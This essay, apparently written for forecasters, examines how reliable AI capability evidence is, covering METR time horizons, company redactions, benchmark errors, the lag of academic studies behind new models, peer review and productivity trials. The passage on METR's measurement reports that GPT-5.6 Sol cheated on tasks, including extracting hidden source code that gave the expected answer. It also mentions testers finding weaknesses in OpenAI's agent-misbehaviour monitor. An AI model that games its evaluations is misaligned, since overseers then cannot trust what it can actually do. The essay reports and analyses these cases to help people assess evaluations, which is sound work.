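| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | No, for its main conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's lowest level, from October 2026 | Yes | Everything, by refusing permission |
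| Anthropic's top level, from October 2026 | No | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model architecture |

Companies also influence when results appear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR publishes its main measurement only after a model is public, and that each measurement takes at least a week or two. If METR gets access on release day, the company's own scores will be the only ones available for that long. METR also skips some models for lack of staff, so a missing result is not evidence that a model did badly. Its September list of recent models without a result included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

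METR has criticised companies under these conditions. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its August *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the review went further, putting the speed-up from AI at just under a factor of two and calling a higher figure plausible.

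These examples show that a company's right to review a text doesn't always soften it. We can't tell from them how often a company has kept a finding from being published, because outsiders would not normally hear about it. METR's newer agreements with Anthropic reduce this problem by letting METR disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

Redactions still limit how far readers can check an argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is better.

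### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR defines length as the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

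METR starts by hiring and timing professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

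The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon and β a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 are a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which imply that β is about 0.6. On that curve the model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

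On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length.

The latest model on METR's chart in early September 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. For its 80% horizon, the table uses the approximate figure from METR's chart that Ramez Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

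| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |

A release can look like a larger or smaller advance depending on whether you compare 50% or 80% horizons. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 82% but the 80% horizon by only 27%. With Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon more than tripled.

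Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and points out that nobody has results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure probably depends more on the curve's assumed shape than on the model.

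### Where the measurement becomes unreliable

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, while its 80% horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes. One would expect both changes if the earlier curve had been too flat.

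That mistake was small compared with the uncertainty about the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model succeeds on about half of such tasks, the standard error of a success rate measured on five of them is about 22 percentage points. Repeating each task six times helps only a little, because a model tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time. METR therefore calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the range for Opus 4.6 was already 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration early in the year could have been a statistical artefact.

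GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
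| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about 18 months of progress. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

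METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Forecasters who treat OpenAI's scores and METR's conclusion as independent evidence would therefore count some evidence twice.

Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and he quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks are artificial. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon lengths themselves,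 unless the error grows with the length of the task.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are much too long for the companies' own work. Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap, because a specialist can often finish one of its tasks much faster than METR's contractors can, perhaps ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the OpenAI gap to a factor of about three, or less than two doublings.

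Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If growth rates continued to differ, that would matter more to a long-range forecast than the present gap. The figures come from the companies, though, and staff may give newer models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

METR has also tried an alternative to pass-or-fail scoring, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.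 The estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, and one contest is weak evidence about research in general.

### Errors in the tests themselves

An independent tester can run a faulty benchmark correctly and still get a misleading score. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI, so the company that funded the benchmark also had a part in checking it.

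Wrong answers in a scoring key usually lower the scores of strong models most. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a model that can solve 20% of the problems loses about 2 points, while one that can solve 90% loses about 9. Progress can then seem to slow near the top of the scale even though models are still improving. Some of the errors in FrontierMath may have been too minor to change any scores, so forecasters can't simply add 42 points to old results.

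In February 2026, OpenAI found faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but did not happen to satisfy the faulty tests would score at most about 84%. A higher score could mean that the model had seen the answers, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI later reported faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

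In both SWE-bench cases, a company whose models are evaluated on the benchmark found the errors. Companies run these benchmarks constantly, so they are well placed to notice when a correct solution fails. They also gain if people stop using a test on which their models do poorly. Outsiders can check a specific complaint about a public benchmark problem, so OpenAI's conflict of interest matters less here than it would for a claim about its private research.

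The choice of problems can also make a test unfair. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those five models therefore started with scores near zero. A new model of the same ability would probably fail different questions and so score higher, which readers could mistake for progress.

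### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics called this marketing, which was a reasonable suspicion because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own tests and published the results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute found a clear improvement over earlier models, including on simulated multi-step attacks.

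This result makes it very unlikely that Anthropic made up the improvement. The simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected organisation would have, so the tests don't show whether the model could break into one. They also can't show whether Anthropic restricted access for safety, publicity or both. A forecaster should raise their estimate of AI's ability to carry out computer attacks, but be more hesitant to raise their estimate of its general abilities. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a wider range of abilities.

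### Making evaluators more independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use private information to verify companies' safety claims, much as accountants verify financial statements. It defines four levels of assurance. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and current practice reaches this level at best. AAL-2 requires more access and covers the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

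Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise them. Each conclusion would expire when the conditions behind it changed, which would help keep forecasters from applying an old finding to a new model. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Epoch and Apollo Research, which might gain work from such a system, but the contributors' expertise is also a reason to consult them.

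In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk that people lose control of AI. Auditors need a clear claim and an agreed way to test it, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Until they have one, she wants companies to publish the evidence so that other experts can debate what it means. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, which appeared about six weeks later, conflict with that proposal.

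Wohnig and colleagues recommend running benchmarks like supervised school exams. The questions would stay secret until the test, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and the organisers would retire and publish some questions after each round. Secrecy prevents companies from training on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Publishing old questions would let people find such errors, but only after forecasters had already used the scores.

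Anthropic has publicly done the most to admit outside evaluators since the September 2026 pledges. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, had engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to several other organisations. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

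Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal powers that regulators have over banks.

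OpenAI promised to match the commitment. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. The test gave outsiders a close look at one safeguard, but was much narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord in September, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

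METR's November assessment of Anthropic is not a test of the new embedded-evaluator programme. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the work began well before the programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment, whereas the programme's October terms allow it to remove only a few categories.

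## Peer-reviewed papers and preprints

Evaluators inside an AI company may see a model before the public does, but academic researchers usually publish long after its release. Three audits from 2026 measured, in different ways, how far behind the tested models are.

### Three audits of model age

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large catalogue of scholarly work for papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, such as diagnosis, legal reasoning or coding. They found 18,574, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model tested with the best model publicly available at the time. The tested model trailed by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of that period, so the gap equals about ten months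 of progress.

The estimate depends heavily on test dates, which most papers do not give. Where a date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Those papers are not representative of the rest. Medical papers stated a date more often than coding papers (28% against 5%), and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

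The 14.84 figure is useful because readers care more about how old the evidence is when they see it. Assuming no delay means comparing the tested model with the best one on sale when the paper came out, which requires very little guesswork about dates. By that measure, the median paper was about 14 months of progress behind on publication day.

Some researchers were much further behind. In 9% of the papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Many of these researchers named their model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 from June 2023. When they instead inferred the likely model from the date, the overall median gap fell to 9.0 points, so vague names explain only a small part of the gap.

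In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how far medical studies lag behind the release of the models they name. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. About half (5,775) had a title or abstract naming a model that the researchers could date. For each of these, they counted the quarters from the latest release in the newest model family the study named to the study's publication. The average lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026.

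Some of that growth was inevitable, because a model that is no longer updated keeps getting older. If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.9 quarters. Their move to newer models offset a little over half of the ageing.

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use AI or not, tested the oldest models. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials used models 4.6 quarters older than other empirical studies did, while preprints used models 1.1 quarters newer. Without the adjustment, the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier and the median preprint one released three months earlier. The size of the gap for trials is uncertain, because when the researchers compared averages instead of medians, it shrank to 1.6 quarters and was not statistically significant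 after they corrected for making several comparisons.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) is the smallest audit. Iacono picked 40 papers by hand, for variety, from the year to July 2026, and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each paper to the paper's appearance. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, and the one laboratory report took 49 days. Iacono did the coding alone in two days, with an AI model's help, and says the sample can't show how common old models are in the field. The audit is useful mainly because readers can check all 40 entries.

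| Audit | Papers measured | How the auditors found them | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Catalogue search across several fields | ECI points behind the best public model at the time of the test | Median 10.45, or 3.52 where the paper gives a test date |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | PubMed search | Quarters since the model family's latest release | Average 6.08 in spring 2026 |
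| Iacono | 40 | Chosen by hand | Days since the release of the newest model tested | Median 395 for journal articles, 56 for preprints |

### Slow research or an old choice of model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials test outdated models mainly because of which models researchers choose, and that better planning could fix this. To check whether the time needed to approve, run and review trials explained the lag, they looked only at model families still under development, meaning that the developer had released a new version in 2024 or later. Within this group, trials were 0.02 quarters behind other empirical studies, and preprints were no more current than either. The newest model came from a discontinued family in 62% of trials, compared with 16% of preprints.

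The auditors acknowledge that only 22 trials tested a model still under development. With so few trials, the true difference could be up to half a quarter in either direction.

A bigger problem is that the audit's measure can hide slow research. It counts the lag from the release of the latest version in the model family at publication, whichever version the researchers used. If a team tests a new model, the developer updates it a year later, and the paper appears three months after that, the audit records a lag of three months instead of fifteen. For families that get regular updates, the recorded lag will be short however long the research took. When the auditors dated each family from its first release instead, the average lag grew about twice as fast.

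Slow research can also move a study into the discontinued group. A team that chose ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was a few months old, made a reasonable choice, but if its trial came out in 2025, the audit counts the trial as a study of a discontinued family. The comparison between trials and preprints therefore can't show whether slow research or choosing old models matters more.

Other evidence does suggest that choice plays a large part. Three of Iacono's preprints appeared on the same day in July 2026, without any delay from journal review, and their newest models were already between 455 and 722 days old. Gringras and Salahshoor found about 4,000 papers in which researchers had apparently tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available. Most used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. Cost may be one reason, since the stronger model is usually more expensive, but neither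 audit measured researchers' motives.

To correct for a model's age, a forecaster needs to know which model was tested, but not why it was old. In the medical audit, only half of the randomised trials that named a model family gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that compared models with one another. Researchers also cannot repeat a test once a company withdraws the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers that were published after the model they tested had been retired.

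### Claims that age quickly and claims that last

Readers often can't tell that a result is old, because the abstract doesn't name the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the models tested. A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its errors using a sample labelled by two people. Using only one person's labels would have given an estimate of 50%, and using only the other's would have given 59%. The odds that an abstract draws such a general conclusion have been rising by about 23% a year.

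Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the models they tested were behind the frontier. Models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% range from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 further away. Forecasters should therefore check the age of the model behind encouraging results as well as discouraging ones.

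Age does not weaken every claim equally. Iacono proposes sorting claims by how much they depend on the latest model:

| Kind of claim | Example | How fast it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability | A test score, a ranking, "AI cannot do X" | Fast |
| How a product behaves | Which requests it refuses, what it costs | Fast, whenever the company changes the product |
| Patterns of error | The kinds of mistake a model makes | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a score |
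| People and institutions | Whether students trust AI, how a hospital adopts it | Often slowly |

Iacono has not tested whether these proposed categories predict which findings hold up, but they fit what has happened to benchmark scores. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 74.9% for GPT-5, although it also changed how it ran the test. A claim that AI could fix only a third of such software problems would soon have been wrong. In the earlier formula for ageing evidence, the yearly uncertainty is large for benchmark scores and small for most human habits.

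Evidence that a model can do a task usually stays useful longer than evidence that a model can't. If a careful study shows that a model can do a task, later models probably can too, so the result remains useful as a minimum. A failure shows only that one model failed with the tools and instructions the researchers gave it. For example, the claim "language models cannot interpret heart traces" might be based on a test of a cheap model that answered once, without tools. A forecaster can restate such a claim with the model's name and the test date, then consider how surprising it would be if a newer model did better.

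Findings about people also depend on the technology they were using. Doctors who ignore an assistant that is wrong a third of the time may listen to one that is wrong once in a hundred. A study of why they ignored the first assistant could still be informative, but its estimate of how often they did so may be out of date.

### A careful trial of 2025 models

A trial of AI help for beginners in a biology laboratory produced both kinds of finding. Experts worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, and models do well on written virology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do the physical work.

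The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

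Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A higher share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

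So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, and it would be a mistake to summarise the result as "AI does not help beginners". The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

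A forecaster can turn that into a likelihood ratio. The trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference if AI doubles the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI makes no difference, so the ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should put the chance of a doubling at about 40% afterwards. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. The same calculation lowers that possibility from 50% to 22%.

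The findings about the models will probably become outdated first. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The findings about beginners may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. People who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The researchers suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but beginners might still not know what to ask.

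Hong and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026, six months after the last session. They warn against using it to estimate the worst that current AI could do, because models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them keep changing. The paper is still good evidence that high scores on written biology tests overstated how much AI helped beginners in 2025. A forecaster needs a reason to think the same is true of newer models.

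### What peer review adds

The biology trial is a preprint, but it has safeguards that many published papers lack, including a public plan and blind judging. Peer review is a different safeguard, and two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent reviewers' decisions are.

In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold, and the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers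 at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

The 23% disagreement rate understates how inconsistent acceptances are, because both committees reject most submissions, which makes agreement easy. Among papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. Acceptance still carries some information, since papers accepted by the first committee were about three times as likely to be accepted by the second as those the first had not accepted (49% versus 15%).

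Prizes and prominent slots deserve little extra weight. When two committees at the 2021 conference reviewed the same submissions, one picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after allowing for strict and lenient reviewers, comes from personal opinion that other reviewers don't share. They also followed the papers for seven years. Among accepted papers, the scores had no detectable relationship with later citations. Among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores later got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones.

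These experiments don't measure how often reviewers miss an error. Committees judge whether work is new, important and clearly written, and two of them can disagree about importance while both believe the results. Citations are also a poor guide to truth, since people cite papers they think are wrong. A forecaster learns only a little about whether a paper's numbers are correct from its acceptance at a conference, and perhaps even less from a rejection.

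Evidence from biology suggests that review seldom changes a paper's main message. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared preprints from early 2020 with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed noticeably in about 7% of papers on other subjects and 17% of those on COVID-19, and most of these changes did not reverse the finding. Acemoglu's ceiling on AI productivity gains likewise barely changed between draft and journal. But such comparisons include only preprints that a journal eventually published, and review may have most of its effect by keeping other papers from publication.

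Review also takes time. In 2021, NeurIPS authors waited four months between the submission deadline and the decision. The best public models improve by 12.5 ECI points a year, or about four points in that time. A claim about current ability is therefore several months old by the time it has been reviewed, and review is good mainly at removing weak work. Waiting makes more sense for claims about human behaviour or economic mechanisms, which lose little value in the meantime.

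### The preprint that MIT disowned

Some errors are too serious to handle by giving a paper slightly less weight. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint that an MIT doctoral student released in November 2024, described an AI tool introduced among more than a thousand scientists at a large American company. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The result drew wide attention because it seemed to be large-scale, randomised evidence that AI was already speeding up research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both prominent MIT economists, had praised it.

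In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's findings or in the origin or reliability of its data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. The author had already submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, which had not published it.

Peer review might not have caught the problem, because reviewers usually assume that the data exist and might have passed a paper whose design and statistics looked sound. The Wall Street Journal reported that the doubts began when a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned how the tool worked. Other people could not check the central claim because the company was anonymous and its records were private. In this respect, the paper was more like a company's account of its own research than a benchmark result.

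The praise added little independent evidence either. The economists could judge whether the paper's argument made sense, but if the data were unreliable, their favourable opinions would be wrong for the same reason as the paper. A forecaster could have limited the error in their forecast by treating the study as one unconfirmed report, and giving it more weight only when another team found something similar at a different company.

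### Who paid for the research

Companies can influence research they don't write by funding it. Medicine has the best evidence on how much this matters. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 in 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in 100 company-funded studies would.

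Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies did about as well on them as other studies, and were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. A company can still get a favourable answer from a well-run study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing which outcomes to measure, or funding only studies it expects to succeed. Some of these choices are legitimate, and a company may also get better results because it stops work on poor products early. A reader who checks only for mistakes in the method will still miss much of the effect.

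AI companies have similar choices, as DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks showed, but that doesn't justify applying the figure of 1.27 to AI papers. Drug companies mostly fund studies of whether their product works. AI companies also fund studies of whether their product is dangerous, and in those a finding of no effect may suit them better. Outsiders can also repeat a test on a released AI model far more cheaply than they can repeat a drug trial.

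The biology trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, whose members would benefit from evidence that their models give beginners little help with viruses. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

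The published plan, random assignment and blind judging would have made it hard for anyone to alter the main result after the fact. Sponsors could have had more influence over earlier decisions that affect how much benefit a trial can find, such as the difficulty of the tasks or the amount of training for the AI group. Participants got four hours of general training in using AI, and the researchers say that more training might have produced a larger effect. There is no sign that the sponsors asked for less training, but the limited training is reason enough for a forecaster worried about skilled users to give the result less weight.

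The advisory board also had to authorise publication, partly because the research could be misused. That is a sensible precaution for work on viruses, but it means a board may have withheld similar studies.

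## Surveys of users and firms compared with measured effects

Trials can also show whether people know how much AI helps them, which matters because many figures on AI's benefits come from asking its users. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR with 16 programmers working on open-source projects. The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

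The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measured effect was the percentage difference in average time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without it.

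| Who estimated it | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (range +2% to +39%) |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took 80. They were reasonably good at judging the tasks themselves, as their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged only AI's effect, perhaps because a developer does each task once, either with or without AI, and can't compare the two times.

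The slowdown may not apply to most programming. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for it and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others. People who rely heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, in which AI cut the time spent on a single set task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

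The models in METR's trial are now far behind the best, so the 19% slowdown it measured is out of date. The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured may have lasted longer, because it depends on people's judgement as well as on the software. But the gap is a rough estimate from 16 people, and it could be anywhere from 22 to 59 percentage points, depending on where the true effect falls within the measured range.

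### The second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a few lines. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

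METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to tell how long each task took.

Suppose developers keep one task in five out of the trial, and AI would halve the time those tasks take. On the rest, it saves 4%. If all the tasks are equally long without AI, it saves 13% overall, but the trial would measure 4%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

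Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that some people nevertheless shared the result online as an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers ten people, and its range includes a slowdown. Still quoting the 2025 result as evidence that AI slows programmers down would be equally wrong, since METR itself believes developers were faster with AI by early 2026.

### Do people still overestimate?

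METR (2026) knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared beliefs with measured effects in the same people. Newer evidence is indirect. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median estimate was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

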